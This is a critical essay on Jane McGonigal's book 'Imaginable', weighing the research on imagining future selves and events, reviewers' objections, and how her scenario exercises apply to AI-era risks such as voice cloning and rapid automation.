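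The best-known study is *Saving for the Future Self* (2009), by the psychologist Hal Hershfield, then publishing as Ersner-Hershfield, with Elliott Wimmer and Brian Knutson. About 20 people in a brain scanner judged whether adjectives described them now, them in ten years, or another person. On average, their brain activity when judging their future selves looked more like their activity when judging another person. People whose brain activity differed more between their present and future selves also discounted delayed money more steeply in a later test. Jason Mitchell and colleagues (2011) found a related pattern in *Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Intertemporal Choice* when people predicted how much they would enjoy things now or in the future.

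The samples are small, and similar activity in one brain region doesn't prove that a person regards the future self as someone else. Behavioural research makes the idea more convincing. Hershfield (2017), in slides for a talk, cites an experiment in which Emily Pronin and colleagues asked students how much of a disgusting drink they would swallow for science. Students committed their future selves to about as much as they assigned to other people, and far more than they would drink that day. The slides also quote the philosopher Derek Parfit on a boy who starts smoking although he knows he may suffer for it in fifty years. According to Parfit, the boy does this because he "does not identify with his future self".

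Researchers also commonly show people pairs of circles that overlap to different degrees and ask which pair best represents their present and future selves. Scientific American's *When I'm 64* reports that those who feel closer to their future selves save more. But this is a correlation, and having savings might make old age easier to identify with. In a survey of 2,818 Americans by the Institute for the Future, 36 per cent rarely or never thought about what they might do in ten years, while 29 per cent did so at least weekly. McGonigal noticed the same problem of cause and effect in her Slate article, where she wrote that it wasn't clear whether regular practice changes the brain's response or whether people who already relate to their future selves enjoy the practice more. By 2022 she was telling KQED that people can build a relationship with their future selves by vividly imagining scenarios.

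In *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self*, Hershfield and colleagues (2011) tested whether seeing an older version of themselves causes people to save more. In one experiment, volunteers in virtual reality looked into a mirror and saw either their present face or a digitally aged version of it. They then divided an imaginary $1,000 among several uses. Those who had seen their aged face put about twice as much into retirement ($172 compared with $80).

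A later field test, *Saving for Retirement* (2023), measured real pension contributions. Nicole Robalino and colleagues, including Hershfield, offered some of roughly 50,000 bank customers in Mexico photographs of themselves made to look older. Those customers were 16 per cent more likely to contribute than the comparison group. This is good evidence that the effect exists outside the laboratory, but it also suggests that the effect is modest, because a relative increase of 16 per cent adds few savers when few people would have contributed anyway.

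An aged photograph also differs from a journal entry about a tick-borne epidemic because it shows people their own faces and is paired with one obvious action, saving money. McGonigal goes further and calls imagining the future self "neurological cross training" that builds empathy for strangers, but the savings experiments did not test that claim.

### Why imagined events seem more likely

Imagining an event can also make people think it is more likely, even if they have learned nothing new about it. The psychologist John S. Carroll showed this in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978). Before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did.

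Derek Koehler (1991) reviewed this and many similar experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*. He argued that people who treat a possibility as true during an exercise start to interpret the evidence as if it were true, and have trouble stopping afterwards. Asking them to explain or imagine a different outcome reduces the effect.

How easily people can imagine an event also affects how likely they think it is. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Students who imagined having it with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. In Bø and Wolff's study of 840 tourists in Bergen, Norway, people who found the consequences of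 a climate event easier to imagine also tended to judge the event more probable (a correlation of 0.44). So a reader who struggles to imagine a strange scenario and gives up may end up more complacent than before.

McGonigal treats this connection as a benefit. She told The Psychology Podcast that the more specifically people imagine a future, the more plausible they find it, and that this is how she gets them to take neglected risks seriously. But the same exercise would also raise the estimates of people who already judged a risk correctly or worried about it too much.

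The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a version of this problem among experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking them to work through scenarios for Canada's future at a time when Quebec might have seceded. As they spelled out more ways each outcome could happen, they judged too many outcomes too likely, and their probabilities added up to more than 100 per cent. The experts he called foxes, who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than those committed to one big idea, were more susceptible because they were good at imagining how almost anything might happen.

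Suppose a reader considers four possibilities for the number of people with alpha-gal syndrome in 2035, exactly one of which must come true. She spends an evening on each, writes a vivid journal entry, and then estimates how likely that possibility is without looking back at the others. The figures here are invented.

| People with the allergy in 2035 | Her separate estimate | Scaled to total 100% |
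|---|---|---|
| Fewer than today | 30% | 22% |
| Between today's number and twice as many | 45% | 33% |
| More than twice and up to ten times as many | 35% | 26% |
| More than ten times as many | 25% | 19% |
| Total | 135% | 100% |

No single estimate looks absurd, and she could defend each one with a story and some signals. The error appears only when she adds them up. Dividing each estimate by 1.35 corrects the total but doesn't make the individual figures accurate, because the future she imagined most vividly may still have too large a share. McGonigal's own scenario, with one person in ten affected, is an extreme case within the last row. A reader who did only that exercise would have no other estimates to add, and so no warning that 25 per cent was too high.

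### Are people experts on their own futures?

McGonigal told Ferriss that "people are experts on their own futures". Research on affective forecasting, the study of how well people predict their feelings, gives some reason to doubt this. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked young academics how happy they would be in the years after winning or being refused a permanent post. The academics expected the result to make a large difference, but those who had already won a post were not much happier than those who had been refused one. People tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them, partly because they overlook how well they adapt.

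On The Psychology Podcast, McGonigal said she generally accepted these findings, though she said predicting behaviour is different. That is often true of familiar choices, but it doesn't hold when behaviour depends on a feeling the person has mispredicted. In *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment* (2001), Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance had women imagine a job interviewer asking them sexually harassing questions. Most expected to be angry, and many said they would refuse to answer. When the researchers staged such interviews with women who believed the interviews were real, the women were more often afraid than angry, and none refused.

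A pandemic or an evacuation is closer to that interview than to a decision about parachuting for fun. The findings on emotion also matter for how McGonigal wants readers to use their journal entries. In the extract on mental time travel, she says that people's feelings in an imagined future help them decide whether they want to wake up in that world. Those feelings are real, as she insists, but they are also forecasts of how people would feel. For a disaster these forecasts will often be too bleak, so an anxious reader will probably cope better than expected.

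### Readiness instead of prediction

McGonigal generally answers criticism of her forecasts by saying that she isn't trying to predict. On The Jordan Harbinger Show's *How to See the Future and Be Ready for Anything*, she said being imaginative was more important than being right. She argued that people who have practised thinking flexibly will be better prepared for the next crisis, whatever its details.

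This is a good answer to anyone who counts scenarios that never happened as failures, since a fire drill is useful even if the building never burns down. It also answers part of Tetlock's objection, because a person can rehearse four futures without believing each is likely.

The answer does not work for the claim about normalcy bias. Saying that people underestimate a risk means comparing their estimate with a better one, so McGonigal cannot promise to correct the bias and also treat probability as irrelevant. The answer also does not help readers decide which dangers to spend money on, because they still need the odds for that.

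Researchers can also measure readiness, but McGonigal acknowledges that they have done little of this. She told The Psychology Podcast that her evidence from Superstruct and EVOKE was "very qualitative" and called for studies that follow people over many years. The strongest result she cited came from a randomised evaluation of the later Evoke programme in Colombia, in which young people imagined helping in a crisis of forced displacement. She said that they could afterwards name more realistic actions they might take, and felt more confident about taking them, than students in ordinary courses on social change. She added that nobody had checked whether the programme later helped any of them in a real crisis.

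## What reviewers said, and how the advice applies to AI

Most early reviewers liked *Imaginable*. Publishers Weekly called it "illuminating" and recommended it as a guide to preparing for the future. Its reviewer also accepted without question that the 2008 game had accurately predicted many aspects of Covid-19. Kirkus Reviews (2022) praised the practical guidance and found the pages on facial recognition interesting and a little scary. The Kirkus reviewer also repeated the claim that a scenario seems less crazy as the reader adds detail. Detail does have that effect, but it also leads people to overestimate how likely an event is. The San Francisco Chronicle praised the book as "bizarrely upbeat."

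Dawn Chan, writing in The New York Times, was less convinced, and the review site Book Marks rates her piece as mixed. Chan wrote that it is hard to be sure the methods work without a large-scale study, and that McGonigal should have looked harder at their limits. McGonigal has largely conceded the first point by calling for long-term studies herself. Chan also asked what harm people might do by picturing the future mainly through their own eyes. She thought the only tangible reward was a feeling of readiness, though she admitted its appeal in 2022. But people can feel ready when they aren't, and the book's subtitle promises only a feeling of readiness.

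### Kunzelman's case against the book

The most thorough criticism came from Cameron Kunzelman in *Real Life*. McGonigal argues that the pandemic blindsided people because they had no experience of imagining such an event. Kunzelman replies that people had plenty of such experience. Mary Shelley published *The Last Man*, a novel about a plague that kills most of humanity, in 1826, and writers have returned to the idea ever since. Two television series about plagues, *The Stand* and *Station Eleven*, aired during the pandemic. He adds that people constantly speculate in daily life about what Putin or the housing market will do next, and that conspiracy theorists imagine whole future worlds.

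McGonigal agrees with part of this. She told KQED that she wrote the book because she was tired of hearing events called "unimaginable" when she and others had predicted many of them. She thinks people avoided thinking about these events because it was stressful, or lacked the means to imagine living through them. She could add that watching a stranger survive a plague on television is very different from working out who will look after your own children. But if two centuries of plague stories left people unprepared, her kind of imagining has to work much better than fiction. Her interviews with players cannot show that it does, because they don't compare the two.

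Kunzelman also thinks the exercises are corporate training in disguise. The Institute for the Future's partners include BP, Mitsubishi and Nestlé. He reads the five kinds of people in the alpha-gal scenario as market segments, and the question of who will be useful as a question about which employees a company should train. He points out that nobody has to be a particular kind of person to help in a crisis.

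McGonigal's career gives Kunzelman some support. On The Jordan Harbinger Show, she said she now did less work for companies and governments and more with the public, but she also described recent consulting for a firm that moves skilled workers around the world. Her politics fit his description less well. In *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*, she said that the World Economic Forum had identified young people's disillusionment as the most underrated global risk. She acknowledged that it could lead to extremism, but it also excited her, because she wants people to work less and care for each other more. Chan's impression was nearly the opposite of Kunzelman's: she saw McGonigal as one of the few people who want games to improve collective well-being instead of company profits. Even if an exercise was designed for companies, it might still help a reader at home.

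Kunzelman makes a stronger point when he says that McGonigal should sort people by need or vulnerability instead of by reaction. Covid exposed deep racial inequalities in health care, and readers who know who believes in a disease still don't know who is most likely to die of it. McGonigal would point to hard empathy in reply. She told Carroll that people excited about a new technology should listen to people harmed by earlier ones.

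However, she said that these people's fears might be unfounded, and that listening to them was useful for learning where resistance would come from and what trauma needed healing before people would accept the change. This treats objectors as an obstacle to a future that someone else has already chosen. It would be better to ask them whether the change should happen at all. In the alpha-gal scenario, a reader could also add a second list to the five reactions, naming people who live far from a hospital, cannot afford an EpiPen or work outdoors among ticks.

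Kunzelman mainly concludes that people already imagine plenty of futures but think too little about how those futures compete. He finds no method in the book for debating which futures are good, and no chapter on opposing futures such as the one white supremacists want.

McGonigal does offer ways to produce rival futures and collect opinions about them. She recommends a method from Jim Dator, a founder of futures studies, who asks for four versions of any future, including a weird one and an upside-down one. Members of her institute's scenario club vote on whether a scenario excites or worries them, and in one of the book's thought experiments readers vote on whether to block out the sun for a decade to limit climate change. But a vote shows only which future is more popular among the voters, who could include white supremacists. Although she is open about her own values, such as support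 for a universal basic income, the exercises work equally well for people with very different values.

This objection also helps explain the pandemic games' largest omission, leaders who played down the danger. Kunzelman lives in a state whose governor campaigned for re-election on having been the first to drop mask requirements. He doubts that the "we" in McGonigal's book includes people who want that. McGonigal has since seen one way to include them. She told Carroll that scientists and political leaders who simulate an asteroid threat at a conference had begun to consider what would happen if a leader told people not to worry.

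### What McGonigal said about AI in 2022

McGonigal made the remarks on AI reported here in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many of them concern deception. She told Ferriss about software that alters the face of a politician, a company's spokesperson or a cult leader to look slightly like the viewer's mother or partner, using pictures from a social network, so that each viewer sees a different version. According to McGonigal, people in studies found the blended faces more trustworthy. She called this "trust warfare" and was certain it would happen.

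She also thought people might turn to audio as faked video spread. When Ferriss objected that faked audio already existed, she agreed, but said nobody yet had recordings of most people's voices, so podcasters would be at risk first. She told Harbinger that a machine might one day call her daughters in her voice with a political message or an advertisement, and that listeners had "at least a decade" to prepare.

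In January 2024, less than two years later, New Hampshire voters received phone calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the primary. The case fits her view that people with many public recordings would be the first targets, but it suggests that a decade was too long an estimate. She had told Ferriss that faked voices were "still in the realm of play" and less serious than the meat allergy, so anyone who followed that ranking would have prepared for the allergy first.

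To counter facial recognition, she suggests makeup in patterns that confuse the software, and says people can learn to apply it from a five-minute video. But she also explains why this might not work for long. When people wore masks during the pandemic, companies improved their software until it could recognise a face from the eyes alone. They could presumably adapt to makeup as well.

McGonigal was more hopeful about work. She told Ferriss that automation and AI left no reason for people to work as much as they do, and that she was already imagining a three-day week as a global norm. She added that new technology had not produced the leisure economists predicted, and that people gain free time only when employers cut hours without cutting pay. If so, workers who imagine a three-day week will still need employers to agree to it, or unions or laws to require it.

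She was equally firm that computers should not simulate society. "Don't put a computer to work put people to work", she told Carroll. She objected to models in which experts decide beforehand how people will behave. That objection applies less well to today's language models, which learn from large amounts of human writing and could play the parts of thousands of quarantined parents overnight. They may still misrepresent how people behave, in ways that are harder to spot than a wrong number in a formula. Her stronger reason for using people is that she wants the game to change its players, and having software play in their place would not make them readier for a crisis.

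### An internet shutdown and a flaw in the web's software

One of McGonigal's scenarios, an internet shutdown, can be tested against an imaginary emergency involving AI. Readers wake up and learn from an emergency message on their phone that the government will shut down the internet at noon, an hour from now, for at least two weeks. In the version she described to Carroll, the reason is a cybersecurity threat, and in the one she gave Harbinger, mobile phone service will stop too. Readers spend five minutes writing about the first five minutes after the message, including whom to call and what to download. McGonigal keeps the task small because people find it hard to make a whole plan.

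McGonigal bases the scenario on real internet shutdowns, which she says happen in dozens of countries, including India. Harbinger planned to book a flight at once to a country that still had the internet. McGonigal asked whether planes could take off during a shutdown and told him to look it up. This is the exercise at its best, because it exposed an assumption in his plan that he could check.

She also recommends installing an app such as Bridgefy, which uses Bluetooth to pass messages from phone to phone, each within about a football field's length of the next. She admits that it works only if enough people nearby have it. The exercise can also have results unrelated to emergencies. One woman played five of these short scenarios in a week and then filed for divorce, because she noticed that her husband did not appear in any of her entries.

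In one imagined emergency, security researchers use AI to find a serious flaw in software that a large share of websites run on. News of the flaw leaks before a fix is ready, and people fear that attackers will use AI to exploit it first. A national broadcaster, an online encyclopaedia and many smaller sites limit access to their pages for several days, while the rest of the internet keeps working.

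This emergency is invented and the comparison is not McGonigal's, but it is a useful test of the exercise. Suppose a family had tried her shutdown scenario a month earlier. They might have written down phone numbers, saved important documents, set aside some cash and found a battery radio. The radio would have helped if they normally got their news from the broadcaster's website, but most of the other preparations would have gone unused. The family would have had no use for a mesh network such as Bridgefy, because site owners had restricted their own pages and the internet itself was still running.

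The exercise would also have distracted the family from the more relevant danger that a shop or clinic holding their personal details might leave a vulnerable site online. Using a different password for every account would have limited the damage, but someone imagining life without the internet has little reason to think of passwords.

A small charity with a website would have gained more. Its staff might have worked out how to reach each other without email, how to take bookings by telephone and what notice to leave for visitors. Those plans are useful whatever takes the site offline. This fits McGonigal's argument that readiness for one crisis carries over to another.

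But the staff would still not have known whether their site used the faulty software, who could install the fix at night or how to check whether an intruder had already got in. They would have needed a list of their software, someone responsible for maintaining it and a tested backup. Imagining the crisis might have led them to ask for these things, but only if one of them knew enough about websites to raise the subject.

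The scenario also gives the decision to the wrong people. In McGonigal's version, the government shuts down the internet and everyone else adapts. When the danger is a software flaw, website owners have to decide what to do themselves, with incomplete information. A closer scenario for the charity would begin on the Friday evening before its busiest weekend of the year, with a rumour that attackers can take over its website and no fix yet available. The staff would have to decide whether to take the site down, and who has the authority to do it.

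### If the change comes within a year

McGonigal told Harbinger that her favourite thing about being a futurist is that people often have "a decade or more" to try out new behaviour before they need it. People may have much less time to prepare for AI.

The best-known scenario of rapid change is *AI 2027* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It describes AI taking over the work of the best human AI researchers during 2027. Each generation of systems then speeds up the development of the next, and by the end of the year AI is better than people at almost every intellectual task.

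If the scenario's dates are right, a reader who put an event in their calendar for March 2032 when the book came out will see one of the decade's largest changes about halfway through those ten years. A reader who starts today and imagines a morning in December 2036 is picturing a world about nine years after that change, with little idea of what happened in between. The ten-year exercise is still useful for thinking about later effects, since schools and hospitals may change more slowly than AI laboratories. But it makes people think they have more time to prepare for the first effects than they do.

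The simplest remedy is to spend more time on the morning one year away, which the book's readers already imagine as a warm-up. An office worker could picture arriving next December to find software doing most of her job, then work out how long her savings would last and which of her skills her employer would still pay for. This version is likely to be more frightening, because McGonigal told Harbinger that distance lets people watch themselves almost as if they were controlling an avatar in a video game, and one year gives them much less of that detachment. People also think more about what is feasible when an event is near, but that helps someone making a budget. The ten-year version is better for deciding what to hope for, such as a shorter working week.

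The date could also be wrong, and the scenario's authors have said that such AI may arrive later. A plan tied to a particular year might therefore come too early or too late. The worker could instead choose a trigger, as readers do when they decide how many days without power would make them move. For example, she might start retraining when her employer stops hiring beginners for her kind of work.

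### Personal readiness and other people's decisions

How soon such AI arrives depends partly on whether companies or governments deliberately slow its development, which no household can decide. Many experts think AI's effects more generally also depend on decisions that households can't make. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a survey of 386 experts. Eighty-two per cent expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key social systems within ten years. Most said that individual "grit" and adapting after the fact would not be enough, and the experts called for an "institutions-first" approach.

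These are opinions, and the experts disagreed about how well people would cope. Forty-five per cent thought people would show little or no resilience, while about half were more hopeful. But their case for starting with institutions is strong, because AI increasingly affects who gets opportunities and services. If an automated system wrongly rejects a job applicant, mental flexibility may help her recover faster, but she still needs someone with the power to correct the decision.

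McGonigal also considers the role of institutions. She told Harbinger that governments find it easier to respond to a risk once enough individuals look clearly at it. She suggested that people might have demanded more readiness if everyone had been simulating pandemics in 2009 and 2010. She told Ferriss that putting power lines underground deserves the kind of radical activism that past social movements inspired. To feel less anxious about drones, she learned to fly one and found out who makes the rules, including the Federal Aviation Administration and local parks departments.

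This is a plausible route from personal to public preparation, but McGonigal gives no example of a game that led to such a demand. Private preparation can also weaken the demand. She told Harbinger that wealthy people are buying property in places likely to cope better with climate change, and people with somewhere else to go have less reason to campaign for safer power lines at home. Agreeing on a secret word for emergency calls is worth doing, since it costs nothing and may protect a family from voice-cloning fraud, but it puts no pressure on the companies that sell the cloning tools.

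Readers could reduce this problem by adding a question to the three that follow each scenario, asking who will make the important decisions and what would change their minds. McGonigal made a similar point to Ferriss about geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. She said people need to discuss now whom they would trust to make that choice and how humanity could give informed consent. The same questions apply to training and releasing powerful AI. A reader's small action this week might then be to write to a legislator, or to ask a union what it will demand before an employer automates jobs.

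Kunzelman complained that the exercises suit organisations better than individuals. For AI, that may be a reason to use them in organisations. Staff at an AI company could imagine the first five minutes after learning that their newest model had caused serious harm, and find out whether anyone on duty would have the authority to withdraw it. McGonigal used to do similar work, helping companies anticipate the harm a technology might do once it had a billion users. She told Harbinger that she had moved away from that work because it was so hard to get people at the companies the power to change what they were doing.
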